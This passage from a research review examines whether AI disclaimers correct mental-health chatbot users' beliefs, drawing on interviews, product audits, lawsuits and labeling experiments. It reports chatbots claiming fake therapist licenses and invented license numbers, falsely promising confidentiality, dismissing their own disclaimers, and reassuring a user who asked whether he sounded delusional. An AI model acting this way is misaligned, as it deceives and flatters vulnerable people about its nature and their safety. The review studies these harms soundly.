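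The same woman felt safer telling ChatGPT about traumatic experiences because it "isn't an actual person" and would not judge her. A notice that ChatGPT was not human would have repeated her reason for trusting it.

Other users understand the difference. One of Kwesi and colleagues' participants thought her data was at greater risk with a chatbot than with a therapist, and doubted that any law protected it. A Reddit user in *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that therapists have to follow confidentiality rules like HIPAA, while ChatGPT offers no clear assurance. Another Reddit user held back in therapy because a therapist might judge or even report what they said, but felt free to be honest with ChatGPT. This user doesn't expect a chatbot to have a therapist's duties and is glad about it, but may still be wrong about who can read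 the conversations.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* followed 18 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, some through a four-week diary. Those who knew a lot about how companies handle data were not consistently more worried or cautious. One reasoned that if a company was going to use her data anyway, she might as well get some benefit from it. None of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed wanted to give up their chatbot, but nine wanted it to detect when a conversation turned to mental health and offer them privacy options at that point.

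*Engagement-Optimized Care* uses this pattern to argue against disclosure as a remedy. Lawmakers who require notices assume that better-informed users would choose differently, but these participants already knew they were talking to a machine and recognized the risks. They continued because they had no good alternative. This seems a sound objection to notices that a chatbot is not human, but a weaker one to notices about confidentiality. The same study found that people told chatbots about diagnoses and trauma partly because the conversations felt private, although the law did not protect them. Some of those people could have learned about that lack of protection from a notice, even if they kept chatting.

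### Human, therapist or friend

Neither interview study reports a participant who thought a human was typing the replies. In experiments, too, nearly all participants knew they were talking to an AI, even without a label.

The interviews and surveys were almost certain to find this, though, because researchers recruited people by asking whether they used AI for mental health or emotional support. Anyone who believed a human was answering would have said no. All the participants were adults, and *Engagement-Optimized Care* excluded people in acute distress. If children or people in a severe crisis are more easily confused about what they are talking to, these studies would not have shown it.

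Many users felt that the chatbot cared about them, which is different from believing that it did. One man in *Engagement-Optimized Care* had built a romantic companion on ChatGPT, and his heart rate went up when they talked. He already knew that she wasn't real and that he was talking to "a literal robot that doesn't care", so it's hard to see what he could have learned from a reminder.

Luo and colleagues collected similar but milder accounts. A 47-year-old man felt cared for and listened to "even though I wasn't talking to a human". A 20-year-old man wrote that ChatGPT had answered like a human who genuinely cared about the loss of his father, but added that it didn't feel as if a real human was behind the messages. Other participants found its empathy fake, and one woman felt "like a loser" for confiding in something that was not sentient. In a survey of psychologists by the American Psychological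 Association (APA), 68% of those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots said that patients felt supported or validated. The survey does not show whether those patients thought the chatbot's support was sincere.

Users said less about qualifications. One woman told Luo and colleagues that using ChatGPT had been like "dealing with a professional helper", which could mean she took it for a professional or just that it gave good advice. Others complained that it was unprofessional. One had asked it to play a therapist and found its answers too general to be useful.

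People on TikTok use the word "therapist" freely. In *It Listens Better Than My Therapist*, Haensch (2025) analyzed 9,923 comments collected in March 2025 from TikTok videos about using AI for mental health. Haensch labeled several hundred popular comments by hand for whether the commenter had used AI for support, what they thought of it, and which topics they mentioned. Haensch then trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on these labels to classify the rest, and personally checked all the topic labels.

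The most common topic was "AI as Therapist", with 1,104 comments, 837 of them from people who had used AI for support. "Not a Real Therapist" had 121 comments, only 12 from users. On the face of it, users are more likely than others to think of AI as a therapist.

I don't think the numbers support that reading.

Haensch's first label covers anyone who reported getting therapeutic guidance or mental health advice from AI, and only some of them called it a therapist. Haensch also found the videos by searching for phrases such as "AI therapist" and "chatgpt therapist", so commenters had already been exposed to the word "therapist". Someone pleased with the advice also has little reason to mention that the chatbot has no license.

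Reddit users who directly compare chatbots with therapists tend to be less flattering about the chatbots. In *Like a Therapist, But Not*, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) started with 4.7 million posts from 47 mental health communities, published between November 2022 and August 2025. They used keywords and a language model to select 5,126 posts in which people described using AI for therapy or emotional support, or asked others about it. They coded 100 posts by hand, tested five language models against those labels, and used the two best to code the full set.

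Only a quarter of the posts compared AI with human therapy. Of these, 639 called AI worse, 478 called it complementary and 163 called it better. Aghakhani and Rezapour write that people most often described AI as complementary, which does not match their counts. The counts are approximate because the best model scored only 0.64 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy for this question. Still, most people who made the comparison do not seem to have thought that a chatbot could replace a therapist. Some of them may still have mistakenly thought of it as a therapist, though a bad one.

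Jung and colleagues read posts and comments from the first year of r/ChatGPT, the largest Reddit community about ChatGPT, and labeled passages by hand until they stopped finding new ideas. Their final dataset had 177 posts and 9,924 comments. One user admitted to treating ChatGPT "like my therapist" while noticing that a lot of what it said wasn't accurate. Another told it to play a fictional psychotherapist named Marie, aged 35, with more than nine years of experience. Someone who writes such a prompt presumably knows that the therapist isn't real. Other users worried that people who wrote these prompts would come to believe they were getting proper therapy, but that worry isn't evidence of what those people believed.

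Jung and colleagues also reworded the quotations to protect users' privacy, so readers cannot tell whether a user originally wrote "my therapist" or "like a therapist", a difference that matters when asking what users believe.

None of these counts shows what share of users hold a particular belief, because people with strong feelings or a good joke are more likely to post. TikTok's users are young, and a few viral videos attract most of the discussion. The busiest video in Haensch's set had 6,046 comments, while the median had 24. The communities Aghakhani and Rezapour studied included one for therapists, so some of the posters may have been professionals rather than people looking for support.

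Many users may never have decided what the chatbot is to them. Most participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* started with schoolwork, planning or other practical tasks and drifted into personal matters. One did not notice the shift until a conversation unexpectedly upset them. Such a person would have seen an onboarding disclaimer about therapy long before it was relevant.

### No validated scale for chatbot users

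No published study appears to have measured the therapeutic misconception in chatbot users with a validated scale (a questionnaire tested to check that it measures what it is supposed to). *TherapyProbe* (2026) warns that the misconception can occur when users form bonds with chatbots, and cites a study in which 18 of 24 users of Woebot and Wysa reported such bonds. This warning only describes a possibility, and users can form a bond with a chatbot without having the misconception.

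Bernaerts measured a related concept, the working alliance between a person and a chatbot, using six statements each rated from 1 to 7. The public averaged 29.1 out of 42 and the students 26.4, so the average answer was slightly above neutral. People with higher scores also used chatbots more often, but the association was modest and doesn't show which came first.

*Watching AI Think* (2026) comes closer to measuring the belief that a chatbot cares. Participants rated statements such as "The chatbot sympathized with me" and separately reported how strongly they believed that chatbots have intelligence and feelings. The second measure is more useful here because someone can find a reply sympathetic without thinking that the chatbot feels anything.

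The ten-statement questionnaire from clinical trials would need major changes to work for chatbots, because it counts the expectation of individualized treatment as an error. A new scale would need separate questions about each belief, such as whether a licensed professional oversees the conversation, whether a court could obtain it, and whether anyone would call for help if the user seemed suicidal. The right answers differ between products, so researchers would first have to establish the facts about each chatbot. They should also use Grisso's scoring rule, under which a correct statement did not cancel out a mistaken one.

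Even a good scale would depend on what people are willing to tell a researcher. Some of Luo and colleagues' participants were ashamed of turning to an AI for comfort, and people who feel that way may not admit to believing that it cares about them. People may also believe something different in a crisis from what they say in a calm interview. The diaries in *Engagement-Optimized Care* recorded conversations soon after they happened, which helps, but only eight people kept them.

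Interviews are a good way to find mistaken beliefs and learn how people came to hold them, as with the student, but they can't establish that her mistake led her to confide in ChatGPT.

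## Audits and case reports: disclaimers in products now in use

Interviews record what users remember believing, but not what was on the screen. Journalists, consumer groups and state investigators have opened accounts with chatbot companies and recorded the notices alongside the chatbots' replies. Researchers have also put the same questions to dozens of AI models and counted the disclaimers. Because none of them asked users what they believed, their work can show that a notice was missing or that the chatbot contradicted it, but not whether a notice changed users' beliefs.

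### The counselor who had practiced since 1999

Character.AI is a website where users create chatbot characters for other people to talk to, and much of this is play. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) examined the opening messages of 2.1 million characters and cautiously estimated that about a quarter belonged to particular fandoms.

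In *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?*, Parks, Travers and colleagues report that a quick Google search in 2025 led them to a therapist character described as having "been working in therapy since 1999", holding a counselor's license and having trained in EMDR, a treatment for trauma. Small text at the bottom read "This is A.I. and not a real person", with an instruction to treat everything the character said as fiction. Parks and colleagues work for Unmind, which has its own mental health chatbot, so they have a commercial interest in criticizing this one. But other people found the same character and kept a transcript.

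The transcript is in the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a complaint that the federation and 21 other groups sent to state attorneys general, licensing boards and the US Federal Trade Commission. When their tester asked whether private information would stay confidential, the chatbot replied that it would, unless a subpoena or other legal process required disclosure. A real counselor might well mention that exception, which makes the promise more convincing. But Character.AI's privacy policy let the company use conversations for marketing and to train its models. When the tester asked for a license number, the chatbot said its code of ethics forbade sharing one.

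A character's creator writes its opening message, but Character.AI's model generates the replies after that, so false claims in them don't necessarily come from the creator. The federation's testers created their own "Trauma therapist" and specified in its description that it was unlicensed. It still claimed a North Carolina license and gave a number, which they could not find in the state board's records. The tester had begun by saying how glad they were to have found a licensed therapist, which may have prompted the claim, but a hopeful user could easily phrase the question the same way.

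The line about fiction does address the 1999 career for a user who reads it and takes it literally. It helps much less with confidentiality, because the user's own messages aren't fiction and the line doesn't mention who can read them. It is also so broad that it covers breathing exercises and crisis hotline numbers, so a user who has found some of the advice useful could reasonably conclude that the notice isn't meant entirely literally.

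### What Character.AI changed

Character.AI revised its warnings in late 2024, after a family sued over a teenager's death. According to Futurism, a spokesperson said the company had also added language for characters with words like "psychologist", "therapist" or "doctor" in their names. The Consumer Federation of America found this extra notice on the most popular therapist character. It read "This is not a real person or licensed professional" and added that nothing the character said could replace professional advice, diagnosis or treatment. The notice was in smaller type than the character's tagline, "I'm a licensed CBT therapist", and disappeared after the first few messages. The emails the site sent to bring users back did not include it.

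Hengesbach and Winters (2026), in *No license required*, found the same wording in January 2026, and it still disappeared once the conversation started. The general line stayed under the text box, along with another sentence: "What is said should not be relied upon as fact or advice." So the identity disclosure stays on screen as an in-chat label, while the qualification disclosure is gone by the time a user has said much about herself.

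For the same report, a researcher held one long conversation with each of five popular therapist and psychiatrist characters, playing an adult who was unhappy with their antidepressant and psychiatrist. All five promised confidentiality, one with the words "That's a promise." Another said it had "been there too" with medication that didn't seem to fit. The site described one character as "a licensed therapist".

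Two of the five characters advised the user to talk to a doctor but eventually gave them a plan for tapering off Prozac. One of the two went on to say, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." A third character said, "I'm supposed to tell you to trust the professionals." This is a disclaimer of sorts, but the chatbot presents it as a formality that it and the user can ignore.

These five conversations show that a chatbot can undermine a notice that is still on the screen. They can't show how often this happens, since one researcher conducted them all, and the script called for a user who kept returning to the idea of stopping the medication.

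In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. The therapist character with the "licensed CBT" tagline had 46 million interactions, according to the 2025 complaint, while the most-used therapist character that Hengesbach and Winters found had 7.3 million. The company may have removed or renamed the earlier character, though neither document says so.

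Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026. An investigator from the state's licensing agency had searched the site for "psychiatry" and found a character called Emilie. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the character's description was "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." According to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, the state says in its petition that the character claimed seven years of practice and licenses in the UK and Pennsylvania. IBTimes UK's *What Is Character AI?* adds that the character allegedly offered to assess whether medication might help, and called this "within my remit as a Doctor".

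These are the state's allegations, and no court had ruled on them when the suit was announced. Character.AI declined to discuss the litigation but pointed to its disclaimers, which it says make clear that the characters are fictional and not professional advisers. If the company still identifies therapist-like characters by their names, "Emilie" would not have triggered the extra notice about licenses. Pennsylvania is relying on its existing medical practice law, while some other states have passed new laws against chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

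### License numbers on Instagram

Meta's AI Studio lets people create chatbots that appear in Instagram's direct messages, alongside conversations with friends and family. In April 2025, a 404 Media reporter told one of them that she was severely depressed and asked whether it was a licensed therapist (*Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*). It said it was a licensed psychologist and that their conversation was completely confidential. When she asked for credentials, it listed a doctorate, a board certification and more than ten years of experience, then gave a license number and offered to help her verify it. The chatbot had made all of this up. Over several weeks, most of the therapy chatbots she pressed for credentials made similar claims, including ones she had created herself.

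Six weeks after that article, the Consumer Federation of America's complaint described much the same behavior. When the federation's testers asked a Meta chatbot about licenses, it claimed to have them in Washington, New York and Maryland, and then in 33 other jurisdictions. The "secure link" it gave for checking them led to a page that did not exist. It also wrongly said that HIPAA protected their conversation, a mistake that some of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed had made on their own.

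Meta's notice on these chats read, "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." It did not mention licenses or therapy, though a careful reader might infer from "inaccurate" that a chatbot's license could be invented. The notice scrolled out of view after the first few messages.

The complaint says that ChatGPT, by contrast, did not claim a psychiatric license or promise confidentiality. The testers on Character.AI and Instagram sought out therapist characters and questioned them about their credentials, so the results don't apply to the ordinary assistants that most people in the surveys were using.

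### What 41 models told people who asked for help

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, tested those ordinary models on a much larger scale. They wrote 19 short cases, ranging from depression and panic disorder to recent bereavement. Each case had three versions, in which a clinician describes a patient, a caregiver describes a loved one, or a person describes their own situation. Each version ended with one of five questions, asking what the model would recommend in general or whether it would recommend any medications, therapies, procedures or apps. They sent every combination three times to each of 41 models from eight developers and collected 35,055 responses.

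Another AI model then checked each response and found that 85% advised seeing a professional, but only 11% said that the responding model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified to give medical advice.

The 11% is the more reliable figure. Human coders who checked a sample agreed with each other on it 93% of the time, and the AI judge agreed with them 92% of the time. It was harder to decide what counted as advice to see a professional. The human coders found such advice in 74% of the responses and the AI judge found it in 85%, so the true share may be somewhat lower than the reported one.

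These two messages correct different beliefs. "You should talk to a therapist" implies that professional help is worth having, but it doesn't say what the chatbot is, and human counselors often refer people to other professionals too. The 11% includes both identity and qualification disclosures, so the share of responses that mentioned qualifications could be even smaller. The study did not look for statements about confidentiality.

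The models advised caregivers and patients to see a professional in 95% of responses, and clinicians in 66%. They said they were not qualified in 14% of responses to caregivers and patients and 6% of responses to clinicians. It makes sense to advise clinicians less often to see a professional, but some of the difference may be due to the diagnosis rather than the person asking. Apart from the two control cases, the clinician's version always named the diagnosis, while the other versions did so less than half the time.

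Statements that the model was not qualified were most common for questions about medication, at 21%. When caregivers and patients asked about therapy or medication, over 95% of responses suggested consulting a professional, compared with a little more than half when clinicians asked the same questions.

The choice of model had the largest effect. For 21 of the 41 models, fewer than 2% of responses included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified, compared with 91% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus. In a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic said it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits as an AI when people ask medical questions. In the audit, none of the nine Claude models said they were not qualified in more than 5% of responses to patients, though each recommended a professional in at least 86%. Anthropic may count a referral as acknowledging a limit.

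Flathers and colleagues sent each question as a single message, without the hidden instructions that companies add in their consumer apps. An app may also display a notice outside the reply. People who confide in a chatbot rarely begin with a case summary and a request for treatment options. The audit is good evidence of what the models do by default, but not of what a user sees after an hour of talking about a breakup.

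### Whether disclaimers have declined

In an earlier study, *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common health questions, 100 of them about mental health, to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models.

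OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers to mental health questions, while three of the four models from 2025 never included one. The baseline is weak, however, because it comes from a single model.

Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice, and deliberately excluded suggestions to consult a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted those suggestions and got a very different result. They gave four models 227 real patient questions, 15 of them psychiatric, in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 responses indicated that the person should consult a medical professional.

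Both results can be right because Reis and colleagues rated each response on a five-step scale by the strongest advice in it. A reply that included both "I'm not a doctor" and advice to make an appointment was recorded only as a referral, so their numbers can't show how many responses contained a disclaimer. The 2026 audit counted disclaimers and referrals separately. It found that models' responses usually include a referral to a professional but seldom a statement that the model isn't one, as the earlier studies together suggest.

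GPT-3.5 Turbo was in both studies, and it gave disclaimers in 80.7% of the mental health answers in the first but only 12% of responses to patients in the second. Much of that gap must come from differences in the questions, the definitions or the version of the model. The gap is far larger than the rise from 0.97% in 2025 to 11% in 2026, so that rise is not good evidence that disclaimers are coming back.

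Comparisons within the audit are more reliable. The table shows how often each developer's oldest and newest models told a patient that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified.

| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 2% | Claude Fable 5: 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 12% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 62% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 1% |
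| xAI | Grok 4.3: 56% | Grok 4.6: 40% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3: 2% | Mistral Medium 3.5: 1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-8B: 8% | Qwen 3.8 Max: 4% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash: 24% | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 28% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6: 27% | Kimi K3: 1% |

Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern across developers or generations, which is fair because Alibaba's models rose from 8% to 91% and then fell to 4%, and some rows compare models of different sizes. Still, six of the eight developers' newest models disclaim less than their oldest, and disclaimers have nearly vanished at Google and Moonshot. The decline that Sharma and colleagues described seems real for some companies, even if their headline figures exaggerate it.

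### What the lawsuits allege

Bélisle-Pipon interprets seven lawsuits, all filed in California in late 2025, that accuse OpenAI of causing psychosis, suicide and other harm through ChatGPT. The allegations were still unproven in March 2026. The complaints quote chat logs at length, so they show what users saw in unusual detail, but the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the excerpts.

Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old Canadian, allegedly came to believe over three weeks that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break advanced security systems. Bélisle-Pipon reports that Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether he sounded delusional, and that it reassured him with answers like "Not even remotely". When he asked whether it was stuck in some kind of role play, it replied that it wasn't, and that he wasn't hallucinating.

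Brooks was mistaken about mathematics, not about whether ChatGPT was a therapist. But his case is relevant because he had already considered that the conversation might be fiction, which is what a notice like Character.AI's is supposed to suggest. If the complaint is accurate, he raised the doubt himself and the chatbot talked him out of it. We can't know whether a line at the bottom of the screen would have outweighed the chatbot's dozens of direct answers to his questions.

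When Brooks complained to OpenAI, he first got automated responses. A support agent eventually wrote that his experience revealed "a critical failure in the safeguards". OpenAI had also said publicly in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as Hengesbach and Winters note. Neither statement is an answer to the lawsuit or relies on a disclaimer.

According to the complaint over the death of Joshua Enneking, who was 26, he asked ChatGPT what would cause a human to review the conversation, and it said that this required imminent and specific plans. The complaint alleges that he then described such plans because he believed someone would intervene, and that nobody came. Bélisle-Pipon reports in a summary table that ChatGPT advised him on how to avoid a police report as well as how to trigger one, so the two sides may dispute what he wanted. If he did expect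 help, he needed to know whether any human was monitoring the conversation, and telling him that ChatGPT was not human would not have answered that.

Character.AI faced similar suits from the families of Sewell Setzer III, who died at 14, and Juliana Peralta, who died at 13. The families alleged that the chatbots did not intervene or offer resources when the children mentioned suicidal thoughts. A judge allowed the Setzer case to proceed in May 2025. In January 2026, news reports said the company had agreed to settle five suits, including these two, on terms not immediately made public. A settlement does not establish whether the company's notices were adequate. Another complaint against Character.AI had alleged that they were "purported disclaimers designed to not be seen".

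Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often notices work, because a user who read one, realized the chatbot was not her therapist and closed the app would have no reason to sue.

### Whether disclaimers mainly protect the company

Critics say that companies write disclaimers to limit their liability, and there is plenty of evidence for this. Character.AI's terms of service, as archived by ConductAtlas, make users "bear all risks" of relying on a chatbot's output, and ConductAtlas notes that the terms also cap the company's liability at $100. The company pointed to its disclaimers when Pennsylvania sued it. Feder, in an article on the law of chatbot therapy, calls the small notices futile when they are followed by advice that seems to come from a real medical professional.

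A disclaimer can protect a company and still inform the user. "This is not a real person or licensed professional" is true whatever the company's motive, and a user who believed the tagline about a CBT license could learn from it that the chatbot is not licensed.

The decline in disclaimers also complicates the objection that their main purpose is to protect companies, since it would then be odd for so many models to stop giving them. O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who suggests that companies have a commercial reason to drop the warnings, because people then worry less about false medical advice and use the product more. He adds that companies escape the obligation to give correct advice by leaving users to judge the answers themselves. Terms of service can give companies this legal protection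 without interrupting conversations.

Motive is hard to prove, but it's easy to check whether a notice is placed where it could inform users. On Character.AI, the statement about licenses disappears as the conversation gets going. The characters promise confidentiality in the chat, and the correct information is in the privacy policy, which most of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed would never have opened. The Consumer Federation of America points out that the companies could have their chatbots answer truthfully when someone asks about a license or confidentiality, which would give users the correct information while they are deciding what to tell the chatbot.

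## Controlled experiments: telling people that they are talking to an AI

An audit can record that a notice was on the screen, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. To test that, researchers have to randomly choose who sees the notice. They have run a fair number of such experiments on AI labels. Most measured political opinions or how empathic a message felt, so applying the results to people who confide in a chatbot takes some care.

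### A label, and a label with the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults chat with a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot had instructions to persuade the participant with facts and evidence, and not to admit that it was trying to. Participants rated the policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted two to six rounds.

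One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first saw a card with the European Union's "AI generated" badge, saying they were about to talk to "an AI chatbot, not a person". They could not click past the card for ten seconds, and banners above and below the chat then repeated the message. This combination of an onboarding disclaimer and an in-chat label was very hard to miss.

The third group saw the same card with a purpose disclosure added. The disclosure read "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and named the position the chatbot would argue for. It also quoted, word for word, the chatbot's instructions to hide this goal. Everyone used the same chatbot, and the server that ran it had no record of what each participant had seen.

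| What people saw | Participants | Average shift toward the chatbot's position | Share who recalled the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 509 | 12.6 points | – |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 points | 97.8% |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points | 79.1% (the purpose) |

The AI label on its own made no measurable difference. Because an experiment that is too small can also miss a real difference, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided that a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter. Once they had adjusted for people's starting opinions, the labeled group had moved 0.06 points further than the unlabeled group, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.97 points less to 2.08 points more. The whole interval lies within the 3.7-point limits, so the two groups count as equivalent.

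The limits were rather generous, since 3.7 points is more than a quarter of the shift that the chatbot produced without a label. But the interval is much narrower than the limits, and it suggests that the label is unlikely to have reduced the shift by more than about a sixth. The label also had no meaningful effect on how warmly people felt toward the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

When the researchers asked people who they had been talking to, 98% of the unlabeled group said an AI chatbot, so the label had almost no mistakes to correct. Nearly 30% of that group remembered seeing a label that had not been there. The people whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed about using chatbots for mental health support also knew that they were talking to an AI.

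The purpose disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), or by about half. Of the people who saw the disclosure, 15.5% wrote something like "I disagree" or "not convinced" at least once, compared with 7.1% of people who saw no label. The disclosure group also rated the chatbot as more manipulative and about five points colder on a 100-point scale, though they weren't significantly angrier than people who saw only the label. They chatted for slightly longer than the unlabeled group, so the disclosure didn't work by making people leave early.

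Even so, the chatbot moved people by 6.3 points after they'd had the chance to read its instructions. The recall figures show that some of them had not taken in the disclosure. For those who had, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced the chatbot's effect by 8.6 points, still well short of the 13 points by which the chatbot moved people who saw only the label.

The researchers had presented the conversation to everyone as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", so all participants had some idea of its purpose. On average, people without the disclosure scored slightly above the midpoint when asked whether the chatbot had been trying to influence them. Stating the purpose outright still made a large difference. Many chatbot users also have a vague idea that the company wants something from them, and this result suggests that they might react differently if the company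 said what it was.

Like scientific reframing, the disclosure explained what lay behind the experience. The test was harder than the one for Christopher and colleagues' slides, because the main outcome was people's opinion of a policy, which they could not get from the card. After reading that the chatbot was trying to change their minds, some people may have been reluctant to admit that it had, which would make the disclosure look more effective than it was.

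The card also combined several pieces of information, and the experiment can't show which mattered. Learning that a chatbot has been instructed to deceive you would make most people wary. If that was what worked, an honest description of a chatbot without such instructions would have much less effect.

### People who did not already know

A label is more likely to correct people's beliefs about who wrote a text when they don't already know. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an "expert AI model" had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

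Without a label, 31% of readers thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, 94.6% thought an AI had written it. This is good evidence that an identity disclosure can correct a false belief about identity, at least when people have no particular reason to doubt the disclosure.

But the label did not change how people responded to the message. The messages moved people by almost ten points on average, and the AI-label group differed from the unlabeled group by 0.11 points (confidence interval about −1.7 to 2.0). The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI. The messages were also factual, and the researchers had corrected the errors in them, so readers could reasonably find the arguments equally good whoever wrote them.

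Labels seem to have more effect on pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that warning labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. A picture is evidence of an event only if somebody was there to take it, so its origin may matter more than the origin of an argument.

The results for conversations are less consistent. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to name a conspiracy theory or another doubtful claim they believed, then had a chatbot argue against it for two rounds. They introduced the chatbot either as an AI or as an "expert". Confidence fell by about ten points for conspiracy theories and five for other claims, with no significant difference between the two introductions.

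They never said that the expert was human. In comments at the end, 45% of the people in that group clearly took the expert for a person, and 21% suspected it was an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on beliefs about COVID-19, with a different result. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 13 points among people who thought they were chatting with a human, compared with about 7 among people who knew it was an AI. Participants found the labeled AI less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves. The researchers had expected the label to help, because people might feel less defensive with a machine.

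The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their "human" partner was human, apparently about a third of the group given the human label. If doubters are also harder to persuade, excluding them would exaggerate the label's advantage. The researchers found no difference in age, education or initial belief between the people they excluded and those they kept. The two groups did differ in gender, but adjusting for this did not remove the effect.

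Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when the subject is their own health, and that people have become warier of chatbots since the earlier study. Both explanations are plausible, and the first would apply to therapy, which is more like talking about a pandemic than about college sports. The policy experiments don't show that people never care whether they are talking to an AI.

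However, this experiment compared an AI label with a false human label. When a company adds a notice to a mental health chatbot, there was usually no notice before, and most users had already worked out that they weren't talking to a human. The relevant comparison is therefore between a label and no label, and only the UK experiment made it in a live conversation.

### Whether an AI label makes people feel less heard

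Experiments on emotional support are closer to therapy, and in these the label does have an effect. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of a reply's content from the effect of who people thought wrote it. Participants received a reply from either an AI or a human with no special training, and the researchers told them, truthfully or not, which had written it.

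People felt more heard when the reply came from an AI, and less heard when they believed it did. According to a press release from USC (2024), where the researchers worked, the two effects roughly canceled each other out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* points out that, as a result, people who received a correctly labeled AI reply felt about as heard as people who received a correctly labeled human reply.

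The label mattered less to participants who had a positive view of AI. People who choose to confide in a chatbot probably have a more positive view than most, so a notice may do less to reduce the comfort they get from it.

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received replies about emotional situations in their own lives. An AI generated all of the replies, and only the label, human or AI, differed. People rated the replies labeled as human as more empathic and supportive, and those replies left them with more positive feelings and fewer negative ones.

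The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care. This is the best experimental evidence on the fourth belief, that the chatbot cares. People seem to accept a machine's summary of their problem more readily than its claim to feel for them. But participants were rating messages, and the abstract does not mention asking them whether they believed the chatbot cared.

Some people who got a "human" reply suspected that the writer had used AI, and the stronger their suspicion, the less empathic they found the reply, even though no notice had told them that AI was involved. The effect therefore depends on what people believe, and someone who already knows that she is talking to ChatGPT presumably finds its replies less empathic from the start than she would if she thought a person had written them.

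Medical advice shows much the same pattern. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that people rated identical advice as less empathic and less reliable when it was labeled as written by an AI instead of a human, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation on each measure. A label that credited both a human and an AI lowered the ratings just as much. That could discourage hybrid services, where a clinician works alongside a chatbot, from disclosing the chatbot's part.

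*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) measured closeness, which is nearer to what users describe when they talk about a bond. German university students spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner. The partner's answers had been prepared in advance, half by real students and half by an AI that had invented six 25-year-old students with biographies. Some participants believed their partner was human, and others believed it was an AI.

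Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by picking one of nine pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. Those who thought the partner was human averaged 4.17, and those who thought it was an AI averaged 3.72. The second group also wrote answers that were about 8% shorter, but those answers revealed just as much about themselves for their length. Their feeling of closeness still rose by about one point during the exchange, compared with 1.2 points for the first group.

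The label reduced closeness but did not prevent it. People in the condition with an AI partner and an honest label knew that they were reading a machine's answers, which described the life and feelings of a student who did not exist, but they still felt closer to their partner. Something similar could happen with the fictional therapists on Character.AI.

*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, notes that people tend to rate AI's words as more empathic but still prefer to receive empathy from a human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* makes the same point in its title. That preference doesn't much help someone like the student who couldn't afford a counselor.

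Labels may also have a drawback. According to USC's press release, AI replies gave people more hope and reduced their distress. If a notice reminds a lonely user that the kind words come from a machine, she may feel less supported without learning anything new. This effect may be small, since *Third-party evaluators* also cites earlier research in which a 25-minute conversation about emotional matters helped people just as much when they believed their partner was an AI.

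### Introducing a chatbot as a person or a companion

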